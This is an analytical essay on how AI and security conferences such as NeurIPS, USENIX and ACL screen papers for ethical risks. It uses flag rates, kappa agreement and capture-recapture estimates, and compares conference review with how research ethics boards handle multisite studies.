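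The check tested only whether a paper had the section in the right place, so it could reject harmless research and pass dangerous research. Reviewers still had to judge the content of the papers that passed, but the rejection figures don't measure how well they did that.

The next year, USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) went further and required authors to provide a stakeholder-based analysis or justify another method. The guidelines organize this analysis around the people the work could affect, the effects on them, the steps that reduce harm, and the decision to go ahead. Suppose researchers find a way to open a common type of hotel lock. The stakeholders would include hotel guests, and the authors would have to explain what happens to the guests if a burglar reads the paper, whether the manufacturer can fix the locks before publication, and why they should publish at all.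 These are much better questions than whether the work has "broader impacts", because they are difficult to answer without discussing specific harms.

Enforcement was still largely about formalities. Authors had to attest that they had read the guidelines and believed their research was ethical, and had to fit the analysis on one page. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the analysis was inadequate or if the appendix had the wrong name.

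In July 2026 USENIX stopped requiring an ethics appendix. The *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for the 2027 conference only strongly encourages one. It gives no reason for the change, but it still requires an appendix on sharing code and data, so USENIX has not rejected compulsory appendices in general. Reviewers must still evaluate the ethics of every submission, and they may ask authors for more information. USENIX now expects most papers to need little ethical analysis and wants to save the effort for work with new or substantial risks. That is a sensible use of time if someone can identify which papers carry those risks.

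### Language models as checkers and ghostwriters

In 2024 NeurIPS tried a large language model assistant that compared papers with their authors' checklist answers and pointed out gaps before submission. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports that authors volunteered 234 papers. Over 70 percent of survey respondents found the assistant useful, and 70 percent said they would revise their paper or their checklist answers. The most common complaints were that it was inaccurate or too strict.

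The researchers also tried to cheat the assistant and found that made-up justifications could improve its ratings. Today's models are far more capable and would presumably be harder to fool. But the assistant was designed to compare the answers with the paper, and the same authors wrote both. A better model could perhaps recognize a danger from the technical content alone, but then the conference would no longer be relying on disclosure.

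Authors can use the same technology to write the statement. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 10 senior and 10 junior security researchers between April 2025 and January 2026. Two of the junior researchers said they copied ethics text from other papers or had a language model write the section. This is close to what the NeurIPS author predicted in 2020, but with a language model, authors no longer need to look up old papers. One senior interviewee considered it a transitional problem that reviewers could correct with their comments. Another compared strict ethics rules to strict password rules, which reduced security by leading people to reuse passwords.

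Two people in a sample of 20 can't show how common the practice is, but its effect on screening doesn't depend much on the exact number. A thoughtful statement used to be some evidence that the authors had thought about harms, because it took effort to write. Now anyone can produce a fluent page in seconds, so a reviewer can't infer much from its quality. Authors who ask a model to list possible misuses and then take the list seriously may well do better than they would have alone, but their statements look much the same as those from authors who gave the list little thought.

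### Whether disclosure can work as a screen

Authors have good reasons to understate harms in these statements. Prunkl and colleagues expected them to focus on minor risks, or on risks that do not threaten their own interests or their employer's. Companies may also worry about legal liability, and 39 percent of NeurIPS papers in 2020 had at least one industry affiliation.

Disclosure works best with the authors who need the least oversight, because careful researchers will describe the danger in their results and have probably already tried to reduce it. Careless researchers will not see the danger. One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees said that the papers with the most ethical problems come from authors who don't realize that ethics applies to them. Researchers who know their work is dangerous but want to publish it anyway can leave the danger out.

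Rejecting papers for the harms their authors admit would not fix this, because authors would then admit less. But when admissions don't affect acceptance, authors have little reason to spend time on them, which is roughly what happened in 2020.

Even if every author were honest, the statements would not separate dangerous papers from harmless ones, because most research has some conceivable downside that an honest author would mention. If reviewers had examined every paper in the 2020 proceedings whose statement used a word for "negative", they would have had to read about 1,500 of the 1,898.

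Hantke and colleagues nevertheless recommend compulsory sections, with an exemption for authors who work through the four stakeholder questions and find nothing to discuss. Their main aim is education. More than half of their interviewees said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect, and one had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security than for any other conference. Compulsory sections are also the only kind that reach people who assume ethics is irrelevant to their work. Two interviewees doubted that these benefits justified the extra work, since few submissions had ever raised serious concerns.

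The educational benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it is what researchers say about themselves, and people who agree to an hour-long interview about ethics are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. Nanayakkara and colleagues could not tell whether the 2020 statements had changed anyone's later research. Most authors seemed to have written them at the end of the project, when there was little left to change. NeurIPS had announced the requirement only that year, so authors might write the statements earlier as they come to expect it.

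A stronger argument for keeping statements is that they give reviewers something to check. If the voice-copying system's authors promise to release the code only to vetted users, the program chairs can hold them to that. Even a careless or evasive statement can help. If it discusses restoring speech to patients at length but never mentions fraud, a reviewer can ask whether the authors overlooked the risk or chose not to discuss it. But Prunkl and colleagues warned that statements can also create a false sense of security, and a reviewer who finds a page of sensible prose may not think to ask what is missing.

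## Selecting the papers that need ethics review

Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS normally see only flagged papers. In 2021 ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 papers, so about 97 percent of submissions never reached the ethics reviewers. If one of those papers was dangerous, better ethics reviewers or stricter penalties would not have helped, because nobody with the relevant expertise would have opened it.

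### How many papers reviewers flag

The number of flags at NeurIPS more than tripled between 2021 and 2024.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (first reported as 500) | 4.4% |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% |
| 2025 | 21,575 in the main track | No published count | – |

The 2021 row covers only the main track. The next three rows add the track for datasets and benchmarks, the tests researchers use to compare AI systems. The 2024 count comes from the official fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2024). The 2025 fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers, up from 377, but does not give the number of flags. *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) also gives no count for the 1,995 submissions to the datasets and benchmarks track, and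 NeurIPS does not appear to have published a count for 2026.

Two counts of the papers flagged for ethics review at NeurIPS 2022 differ. Luccioni and colleagues, who chaired the review that year, reported 419 in the main track and 81 in the dataset track, or 500 in all. A year later, their successors reported 362 and 112, or 474, in a table marked as preliminary. Neither group explained the difference. The later dataset figure equals the earlier 81 plus the 31 papers with confirmed ethical issues, so someone may have counted those papers twice, but this is a guess.

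The flag rate probably depends heavily on who the reviewers are and what the form asks them. In 2022, about a third of the flagged main-track papers had no stated area of concern or only "I don't know". The 2023 form removed both options, which probably discouraged some idle flags. The 2023 chairs were pleased that the rate had fallen, especially in the dataset track, where it went from 25 percent to 11 percent, and they took this to mean that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But the overall rate rose to its highest level yet in 2024, and the same reasoning would imply that researchers had become less careful.

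The 2021 conference of the ACL's North American chapter, NAACL, asked reviewers to consider a list of ethics questions and briefly explain any flag. They sent 143 of 1,797 main-track papers, or 8 percent, to ethics review (NAACL, 2021), nearly three times the NeurIPS rate that year. Language research uses a lot of text by and about real people, which may explain part of the gap, but the specific questions probably contributed too.

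ICLR publishes its reviews, even for rejected papers, so outsiders can count how many submissions are flagged for ethics review. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) found 107 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026.

### Which concerns they raise

A reviewer who flags a NeurIPS paper chooses one or more areas of concern from a list. The table gives the number of papers flagged in each area. A paper can appear in several rows.

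| Area of concern | 2021 (265 papers) | 2023 main track (395 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 (13%) | 122 (31%) |
| Privacy and security | 51 (19%) | 91 (23%) |
| Inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms | 22 (8%) | 83 (21%) |
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 52 (20%) | 76 (19%) |
| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 47 (18%) | 63 (16%) |
| Responsible research practice | 30 (11%) | 61 (15%) |
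| Failure to comply with the Code of Ethics | Not on the list | 53 (13%) |
| Legal compliance | 28 (11%) | 39 (10%) |

(NeurIPS published slightly higher percentages for 2023, because it divided that year's counts by the 362 papers of 2022.)

The list has no entry for misuse. The closest is "inappropriate potential applications", and the example in the 2021 list was human rights concerns. Reviewers chose this entry for 76 papers in 2023, about 0.6 percent of main-track submissions, and the share was almost the same in 2021. Some of those flags must have been about uses that are harmful in themselves, such as police profiling, rather than misuse. Reviewers may also have flagged misuse under "privacy and security", although the example there was consent. So the share of submissions flagged for misuse is unknown, but it is probably well below 1 percent.

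Reviewers do notice some misuse. In 2021 the ethics chairs saw papers on generating fake text, faces and voices, and papers that described attacks on working systems whose operators had not been warned. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) name attacks on language models as one of three prominent themes among the papers that its ethics committee reviewed. In all these cases the danger is easy to see from the paper's subject.

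### Two committees for each of 882 papers

A 2021 experiment at NeurIPS provides unusually good evidence on how consistently reviewers raise flags, although its main purpose was to measure how often two committees would disagree about accepting the same paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the program chairs chose 10 percent of submissions at random and gave each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers. They then made a copy of each paper and randomly divided its reviewers and area chairs between the two copies, without telling the committees about the experiment. When the first reviews went out to authors, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review.

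Of these papers, 23 had their first copy flagged and 22 had their second copy flagged. Only three had both copies flagged.

| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First committee flagged** | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| **First committee did not flag** | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| **Total** | 22 | 860 | 882 |

The committees made the same choice on 843 of the 882 papers, or 95.6 percent. Nearly all of these were papers that neither committee flagged. Two committees that flagged papers at random, at the same rates, would still agree on 95.0 percent.

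Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures how far two judges got from chance agreement toward perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement expected by chance is the product of the two committees' flag rates plus the product of their rates of not flagging, or (23/882 × 22/882) + (859/882 × 860/882) = 0.9503. Observed agreement is 843/882 = 0.9558. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (0.9558 − 0.9503)/(1 − 0.9503), or about 0.11.

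For decisions to accept or reject, the same experiment gives a kappa of about 0.34. The committees disagreed on 23.0 percent of papers, compared with the 35.1 percent expected by chance. The ethics flags were much more random than NeurIPS acceptance decisions, which many researchers consider a lottery.

Judges find it hard to agree on any rare category. The committees also chose the best papers for talks and other special recognition. They picked 29 and 25 of the 882, again with only three in common, which gives a kappa of about 0.08. So they disagreed about ethics partly because they were looking for a few papers among hundreds. Their ethics flags still overlapped more than chance would predict. Random flagging would have produced an average overlap of 0.6 papers, and an overlap of three or more less than 2 percent of the time.

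When one committee flagged a paper, the other flagged it only about 13 percent of the time. Authors whose paper is flagged and rejected can submit it to another conference, and if the new reviewers behave like the second committee, the concern will probably not come up again. Nishi and colleagues warn of this. The current NeurIPS handbook makes it more likely by telling reviewers not to look for a resubmitted paper's earlier reviews, a rule meant to protect the authors' anonymity.

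### Estimating how many papers they missed

Bengio and colleagues could not count the papers that reviewers had missed, but two independent searches of the same set of papers allow a rough estimate of that number. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

We can estimate how many papers deserved a flag the way biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and fish again. If a third of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. Here the first committees flagged 23 papers. The second committees flagged 22, and the first had also flagged three of those (14 percent). So the 23 papers should be about 14 percent of all the papers that deserved a flag, which makes roughly 169.

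This simple calculation tends to come out too high when the overlap is small. Chapman's version of the formula corrects for that by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

(23 + 1) × (22 + 1) / (3 + 1) − 1 = 137

On this estimate, each set of committees found about one in six of the papers that deserved a flag. Together they found 42 and missed about 95. If the proportion was the same throughout the conference, roughly 1,360 of the 8,765 papers under review deserved a flag, five times as many as got one. With two reviews per paper, each of the 105 ethics reviewers would have had about 26 papers to read instead of four or five.

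The method rests on four assumptions. Two of them hold well here:

- The population does not change between the two catches. The copies were identical, so this is true by design.
- The second catch does not depend on the first. The chairs assigned reviewers to the copies at random and kept the experiment secret, which is better than most biologists can manage.

The other two assumptions are false, and they push the estimate in opposite directions. One is that all the papers that deserve a flag are equally easy to catch. Both committees are likely to notice a conspicuous paper, such as one on recognizing faces in a crowd, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method also can't count papers whose danger no ordinary reviewer would recognize, and many dual-use papers are probably of this kind.

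The method also assumes that every flagged paper deserved its flag. False positives make the estimate too high, because they add to the number of papers each committee flags but rarely to the overlap, since two committees are unlikely to wrongly flag the same paper. False positives were common. Among the flagged papers that two ethics reviewers read in 2021, both reviewers said there was no ethical issue in about 35 percent. Removing that share from each committee's flagged papers leaves about 15 and 14. If the three papers that both committees flagged all deserved it, the estimate falls to 59 papers, of which each committee found about a quarter.

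A stricter test would count a flag as genuine only if neither ethics reviewer marked the paper as free of ethical issues, which was true of 39 percent of flagged papers. That leaves each committee with nine papers out of an estimated 24, so each still missed more than 60 percent.

The original estimate also depends on an overlap of only three papers. It would have been 109 with four papers in common and 183 with two. A conventional 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 80 to 300, and it does not account for the false assumptions. The figure of 137 is therefore unreliable as a count. A much safer conclusion is that a NeurIPS committee in 2021 missed most of the papers that another committee would reasonably have flagged.

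These calculations cover every kind of ethical issue, including missing consent forms and withdrawn datasets. Dangerous papers are far rarer. Suppose 20 of the 17,491 submissions in 2024 could have contributed to serious harm, and reviewers flagged one in six of them. About three of that year's 958 flags would have been on dangerous papers, and the other 17 dangerous papers would have gone through ordinary review with no ethics check.

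### Harmless papers that reviewers flag

Flagging more papers would catch more of the dangerous ones, but ethics reviewers already spend much of their time on papers with nothing wrong. In 2022, 115 of the 419 flagged main-track papers came with no specific concern. Luccioni and colleagues had to check all 115 by hand, and found no apparent ethical issue in 103, about a quarter of all main-track flags. The true share of false positives could be higher, since this count covers only the flags with no specific concern. In the dataset track, 50 of the 81 flagged papers had no apparent issue.

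Some false positives come from reviewers who misunderstand or misuse the flag. Bengio and colleagues found that some reviewers had flagged papers they didn't like, for instance because the results were poorly presented. Others reported plagiarism, which was supposed to go to the program chairs, because the form mistakenly listed it as an ethical issue.

Reviewers in 2022 suggested that NeurIPS require a written reason for every flag. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the ACL's conferences, already requires one, but its ethics chairs, Alikhani and Prabhakaran, reported in 2024 that a "huge majority" of flagged papers had no real justification. Reviewers left the field empty or wrote something like "N/A" or "No ethical concerns". Those who wrote that there were no concerns had presumably misread the form.

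Other reviewers flagged papers because of their topic. Alikhani and Prabhakaran list several kinds of paper that reviewers wrongly assumed must always have an ethics review, including those that use human annotators and those on medicine, law or ethics. Reviewers also flagged datasets for detecting misinformation because of their possible dual use. The chairs answered that a sensitive topic is not enough, and that ethics review is for risks outside the current norms of the field. This is a sensible way to limit the workload, but it excludes risks that have become normal. If hundreds of papers a year improve voice cloning, another paper that does so would not need ethics review under this rule.

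Having ethics chairs assess flagged papers first, as the ACL's conferences do, takes little work and deals with false positives. At ACL's 2024 conference, the chairs judged that 75 of 391 flagged papers needed a full review. Reviewers completed 56 of these reviews and found an issue in all but one paper. ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, a table that the chairs keep for their successors, shows similar reductions. At EMNLP 2024, another ACL conference, ethics reviewers read 73 of 369 flagged papers. At ACL 2025, they read 154 of 262 and found no real issue in 24.

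A few experienced people can therefore discard most of the false positives quickly, so it is reasonable to ask ordinary reviewers to flag papers more freely. A chair can dismiss a needless flag in a few minutes, but the chairs choose only among flagged papers, so a missed one may never get another look.

### Why reviewers miss misuse

In 2021 only eight NeurIPS papers had a flag from more than one reviewer, although nearly every submission had at least three reviews. Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 flagged ICLR papers and similarly found that, in most cases, one reviewer out of three to five raised the concern while the others discussed technical matters. Reviewers may disagree a little less than these numbers suggest, because once one has flagged a paper, the others have no need to. Still, whether a paper gets an ethics review depends largely on whether it happens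 to be assigned a reviewer who thinks about ethics.

Conferences choose reviewers for their technical knowledge, and finding enough qualified ones is becoming harder. Submissions to the NeurIPS main track rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, when the conference needed more than 20,000 reviewers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) acknowledges that this meant more inexperienced reviewers and that the pool might not be qualified on new topics. A reviewer who struggles to follow a method is unlikely to work out how a criminal might use it.

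*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) discusses whether ordinary reviewers or a separate committee should review ethics. Ordinary reviewers may not be qualified to judge ethics or may not want to spend time on it. With a separate committee, only its members need thorough training. But ordinary reviewers still decide which submissions the committee sees, and the paper accepts that some that need an ethics review will go unflagged.

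The potential for misuse is particularly easy to overlook because the evidence for it is mostly outside the paper. If researchers collected photographs without consent, a reviewer can usually tell from the paper's description of its data. To see the danger in a method for predicting which molecules are toxic, a reviewer has to realize that someone might want toxic molecules, and know whether making them is harder than identifying them. A chemist who works on weapons control would know that, but a machine learning reviewer would check whether the predictions are accurate, and rate the paper more highly the more accurate they are.

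The same reviewer may be unsure what is worth reporting. ICLR's chairs wrote in 2023 that ethics review has "blurry boundaries" with policy, technical expertise and law. A reviewer who suspects a problem but can't prove it may not report it. FAccT, a conference on the fairness and accountability of computer systems, tries to prevent this. Under its guidelines (FAccT, 2026), reviewers only have to decide whether an expert should look at a concern, and don't have to assess it or provide evidence for it. They have a checkbox and a comment field for reporting it. This should help when a reviewer has a vague worry, but not when the reviewer hasn't noticed a problem.

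### Searching for keywords

The NeurIPS chairs searched the 2021 submissions for withdrawn datasets, such as Tiny Images (a large collection of small pictures from the web), and for papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. Both searches found papers that reviewers should have flagged. The 2022 chairs searched for terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition" and again found papers with clear ethical issues that reviewers had missed. Neither group published how many papers it found.

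A search has advantages over reviewers. It covers every submission, takes almost no effort and gives the same answer each time. It can also run on the day of the deadline, which would give ethics reviewers weeks more to read the papers. Bengio and colleagues recommended an early, systematic search for this reason.

Withdrawn datasets are ideal to search for because they have distinctive names and a paper either used one or didn't. Someone still has to check the results, because the NeurIPS Code allows researchers to use a withdrawn dataset to audit or criticize it, but checking takes a few minutes.

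The search works much less well for misuse. Words indicate a paper's topic, and a paper on detecting fake voices contains most of the same words as a paper on making them. A search for "toxicity" would find the chemistry papers, but also many papers on filtering insults out of online comments. This would produce many false positives like those Alikhani and Prabhakaran complained about, where reviewers flagged papers by topic alone. Authors who wanted to avoid attention could also choose other words.

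The 2022 chairs chose topics that had needed extra scrutiny in the past, so their search could find papers like those that had already caused trouble, such as the 2018 paper on recognizing Uyghur faces. It would have missed an ordinary paper on predicting toxicity until Urbina and his colleagues showed in 2022 what harm such software could do, because nobody had thought to list the subject before then. To find a paper like that, a person or perhaps a language model has to read the method and ask what else it could be used for.

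## Getting reviewers to reach the same judgement

In 2021 NeurIPS assigned two ethics reviewers to each flagged paper. If a different pair would have reached the opposite conclusion, the outcome depends partly on luck, even if every reviewer is careful.

IRBs provide plenty of evidence on this problem. Until recently, an American trial that ran at twenty hospitals usually went to twenty boards, which all read the same protocol and applied the same federal rule. This works quite well as a natural experiment on whether reviewers agree.

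### One protocol, many boards

*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (2011), by Lura Abbott and Christine Grady, covers 43 published studies of American boards. Of these, 16 examined how boards differed in reviewing the same multisite project. Boards disagreed about which type of review a project needed, what researchers had to change and what a consent form should contain.

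In *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions*, Silverman, Hull and Sugarman (2001) compared 16 boards that had approved the same trial, which tested two ways of setting a ventilator for patients with acute lung injury. One board waived informed consent, five allowed consent by telephone, and three allowed the trial to enroll prisoners. Silverman and his colleagues also checked each board's approved consent form against the basic elements that federal regulations require. Only three forms were complete. Six lacked one element, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four.

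The incomplete forms are more worrying than the differences over telephones, because the required elements are on a short written list, while reasonable people can disagree about whether a phone call is good enough. 13 of the 16 boards failed to apply that list, unless they had deliberately waived the missing elements, which the regulations sometimes allow.

Boards also disagree about how dangerous a study is. In 2003 McWilliams and colleagues followed one genetic study through 31 boards, whose ratings of its risk ranged from minimal to high, according to a post from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center. Seven boards gave it expedited review and 24 sent it to a full meeting. Expedited review is only for studies with no more than minimal risk, so a board's risk rating determines how much scrutiny a study gets.

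Reports of disagreement between ethics committees probably exaggerate the problem, because researchers whose committees all agreed had little reason to write about it. Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making* that most of the British evidence came from investigators who had sent one study to many committees and found the experience frustrating.

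In their own, fairer test, three English committees each reviewed the same 18 applications over twelve months. The researchers had picked the applications to cover several types of study and both new and experienced applicants. For each application, only one committee's decision counted, and the other two received it as an unmarked dummy among their meeting's real work. All three committees made the same decision on 11 of the 18 applications, and on one they made three different decisions.

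Angell and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.286, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. With so few applications, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.73, which is compatible with anything from no real agreement to a great deal. The published decisions also show why the figure is so low. Any two of the committees agreed 76 percent of the time. But about four in five decisions were "provisional", meaning that the committee wanted changes or more information, so they would have agreed 66 percent of the time by chance. (These figures count the single outright approval as provisional, as the researchers did.)

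### Similar verdicts for different reasons

More recent evidence comes from England's Health Research Authority, which oversees the committees there and sometimes audits them by sending the same study to many of them. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analyzed the minutes from two of these audits. It added a third exercise from *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (Gale, Hyde and colleagues, 2016), in which the committee members did not know that anyone was comparing them.

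For each committee, Trace and Kolstoe calculated the share of separate points in its minutes that more than half of the committees had also discussed. The table gives the average share. It also gives the chance that two randomly chosen committees reached the same opinion, calculated from the published counts.

| Study under review | Committees | Opinions | Chance that two committees agreed | Share of points that most committees discussed |
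|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavorable | 49% | 23% |
| Sleep boxes for newborns who share a bed with a parent | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavorable | 61% | 35% |
| Transfusion practices for premature babies | 12 | 9 favorable, 3 unfavorable | 59% | 32% |

So, on average, between 65 and 77 percent of the points that a committee discussed came up at only a minority of the committees. In the herbal medicine study, the 15 committees raised 130 different points, and only eight came up at more than half of the committees. Trace and Kolstoe note that committees in earlier studies also agreed fairly well on the verdict but gave different reasons for it. If the reasons vary this much, some of the agreement on verdicts is probably a coincidence, made more likely because "provisional" is such a convenient answer.

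One weakness of the two audits is that the committees knew about them, and some seem to have overcompensated while others said curiously little. Another is that the committees could not question the researchers as they normally would, and a committee with unanswered questions is more likely to turn a study down. In the transfusion trial, ten of the twelve committees asked for a written response, and eight of those ten then approved the trial.

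That trial is also the most useful of the three for thinking about AI conferences. The researchers wanted to enroll babies by default unless the parents objected. All twelve committees noticed and discussed this. Nine accepted it, and three concluded that it was ethically invalid, two of them for any randomized trial. Better training in spotting problems would not have helped, because the committees had all noticed the default enrollment and disagreed about whether it was wrong.

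### Why boards disagree

Nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes to the variation. Letters and minutes record what a board decided but seldom how it reached that decision. The Petrie-Flom Center's post said there was no known research that identified the root causes of the variation, and Trace and Kolstoe could not tell why similar discussions had ended in different opinions.

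A common explanation for why boards reach different judgements is that some have more staff, time and training than others. The sociologist Laura Stark thinks there is a second cause. For her book *Behind Closed Doors* (2011), she watched three boards at work and surveyed the chairs of others. She told a workshop, summarized in the National Academies' *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*, that members compared a protocol with cases they had already decided, which she calls local precedents, and rarely applied broad rules such as the Common Rule.

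Review boards can each follow their own precedents and still disagree with each other. A board that once received complaints from students who felt pressed into joining their professor's experiment may look for pressure in every classroom study for years afterward, while a board that never had such a complaint may ask about data storage. Stark saw nothing inherently wrong with precedents, but thought they caused trouble when boards applied them to studies at many sites or to new kinds of research. Precedents also depend on what members remember. A board whose members stay for years tends to look for a narrow set of problems, and one with high turnover tends to decide similar cases differently over time.

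Precedents matter so much partly because the written criteria are vague. "Minimal risk", for example, is hard to judge even in studies that only analyze existing data, which are the closest thing in an IRB's work to ordinary machine learning. *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk* (2024) asked IRB experts to comment on model answers for an application for such a study and found "fundamental disagreements" about the risk. One participant observed that some conservative institutions might see more than minimal risk in a database of sensitive, identifiable records, while others would disagree.

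Decisions also depend on who sits on the board. "Different IRBs have different people on them with different opinions," an analyst at Ohio State University said in *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions* (2022), which adds that decisions can vary even within one board. *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, an interview study, links differences between boards to an institution's history and to the personalities of chairs and outspoken members. A board that has never dealt with a treatment may also judge it more cautiously, according to *Pediatric specific challenges of the single institutional review board mandate*.

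Finally, boards worry about liability. Stark noted that institutions remain legally accountable for their own researchers, so many interpret the rules strictly and hesitate to defer to a board elsewhere. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes a study of nurses at 14 hospitals. The study's organizers strongly encouraged each site to accept the lead university's review, but only one did.

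The same study is also the best counterexample to this disagreement. The organizers gave every site a model application, a consent form and suggested answers, all of which the lead university's board had already approved. Twelve sites used expedited review and two used a full board, and none required changes to the protocol or consent form. Patel and colleagues credit both the templates and the project itself, which asked nurses to report everyday operational failures anonymously and involved no patients. Such a mild project gave the boards little to disagree about. The boards also knew that another board had approved the documents, so some may have deferred to that decision rather than reaching the same judgment independently.

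### When variation is legitimate

Griffen Allen defends some of the variation between boards in Harvard Medical School's *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?* People differ in how much they mind a given harm, so the right decision may depend on who the subjects are. For example, a temporary inability to exercise hard may matter more to a board that serves soldiers than to one that serves the elderly. Reasonable people also disagree about morality, and Allen sees no reason why boards should not. On this view, the problem is that boards keep their reasons private, so honest disagreements look arbitrary to outsiders. Allen does not defend boards that are ignorant of the rules or understate risks for financial reasons.

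Some local facts clearly matter. For *Local Knowledge and Single IRBs for Multisite Studies* (2019), Klitzman, Pivovarova and colleagues interviewed 103 people at 20 boards that review for several sites. One interviewee pointed out that a $100 payment is modest in the San Francisco Bay Area but could pressure a poor person in Mississippi to take part. Another described a drug study whose high-fat menu included no fish, in an area where many participants were Catholics who would not eat meat on Fridays.

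But local values probably don't explain most of the variation. Many of Klitzman and colleagues' interviewees thought people overstated the importance of these values. A follow-up to the comparison of three English committees, *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007), examined their 54 letters about the 18 applications. Informed consent was the most common concern and community considerations the least common. All three committees also served the same part of the English Midlands, so there was little local difference between them.

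Conferences cannot justify inconsistent ethics reviews by pointing to local differences, because two reviewers of one NeurIPS paper are judging the same work, which the same worldwide audience will read. Conferences can still appeal to honest moral disagreement, but then the authors should at least learn what the disagreement is about.

### What a single board changes

The United States eventually dealt with conflicting decisions by having fewer boards review each study. The National Institutes of Health has expected most multisite studies it funds to use a single IRB since January 2018, and the Common Rule has generally required one for federally funded research at multiple US sites since January 2020. *Requiring a Single IRB for Cooperative Research in the Revised Common Rule* (Dove, 2019) reports that more commenters opposed the proposed Common Rule requirement than supported it.

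A single board removes disagreement between sites, but its decision isn't necessarily better, and another board might have decided differently. If 12 boards review a trial and three object, the researchers at least find out that the design is controversial, whereas with one board they learn only what that board thinks. Any mistake a single board makes also applies at every site. Klitzman and colleagues found that the few existing studies of central boards had looked only at efficiency, and that no published research had directly examined the quality of their reviews.

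The single board may also know less about the researchers. One chair in Klitzman and colleagues' study kept a mental "turkey" list of investigators who were clueless or always took shortcuts, and thought this knowledge was lost when a distant board did the review. Others welcomed the distance because it made favoritism harder. Conferences that hide authors' names from reviewers likewise make it harder both to play favorites and to use what reviewers know about the researchers.

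Britain went further than a single decision per study and put its health research committees under central management. Dove observed five of them over a year, expecting the usual inconsistency, but found that they behaved very similarly. Dove attributes much of this to a strong central regulator with committed leadership. The finding seems to conflict with that of Trace and Kolstoe, whose committees answered to the same authority, but Dove observed ordinary meetings and did not give the five committees the same study to review. A regulator can probably get committees to follow the same procedure more easily than it can get them to share the same concerns.

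### How often NeurIPS ethics reviewers agreed

In 2021, 202 flagged papers at NeurIPS received two ethics reviews. Bengio and colleagues reported that for 61 percent of these papers, at least one ethics reviewer ticked a box to say there was no ethical issue. In 42 percent of those cases, the other reviewer thought there was one. The two reviewers therefore disagreed about whether there was an ethical issue in roughly a quarter of the 202 papers.

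| Ethics reviewers' answers | Calculation | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither saw an issue | 0.61 × 0.58 | 35% |
| One saw an issue and the other did not | 0.61 × 0.42 | 26% |
| Both saw an issue | 1 − 0.61 | 39% |

They agreed on 74 percent of papers (35 + 39), so for about a quarter, NeurIPS would have gotten a different answer depending on which of the two it asked.

To find kappa, we need the agreement expected by chance. The average reviewer saw an issue in 52 percent of papers (the 39 percent where both did, plus half of the 26 percent where they split). Two reviewers who saw issues at random at that rate would agree on 0.52² + 0.48², or about 50 percent, of papers. The observed agreement was 74.4 percent, so kappa is (0.744 − 0.501)/(1 − 0.501), or about 0.49.

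That is far higher than the 0.11 for the flags that ordinary committees raised the same year, and higher than the 0.34 for decisions to accept or reject. But kappa depends heavily on how common the problem is, and the papers in these two comparisons were very different, so the higher figure doesn't by itself show that ethics specialists agree with each other more than ordinary reviewers do.

Reviewers' kappa can fall when ethical issues are rarer, even if the reviewers are just as accurate. Two reviewers who each judge 85 percent of papers correctly and make their mistakes independently will agree 74.5 percent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If half of the papers have an ethical issue, they would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, so their kappa is 0.49, the same as at NeurIPS. If only one paper in 50 has an issue, they still agree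 74.5 percent of the time, but each marks about 16 percent of papers, nearly all of them wrongly. Two people marking that many papers at random would agree 72.6 percent of the time, so the reviewers' kappa is 0.07.

The ethics reviewers saw only papers that somebody had already flagged, and a typical reviewer found an issue in about half of them. The ordinary reviewers saw all the submissions and flagged fewer than 3 percent. So we can't conclude from the difference between kappas of 0.49 and 0.11 that ethics reviewers have better judgment, although they may. The English committees agreed slightly more often than the NeurIPS ethics reviewers, 76 percent against 74, but their kappa was much lower because one outcome made up most of their decisions.

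There are other reasons to think 0.49 overstates how well ethics reviewers agree. The flag probably told both of them what the concern was, so they did not have to find it separately. They also joined the other reviewers' discussion of the paper, and anyone who changed an answer after reading a colleague's comments would have raised the agreement. We also can't tell from this figure whether two ethics reviewers would pick the same papers from the unflagged 97 percent.

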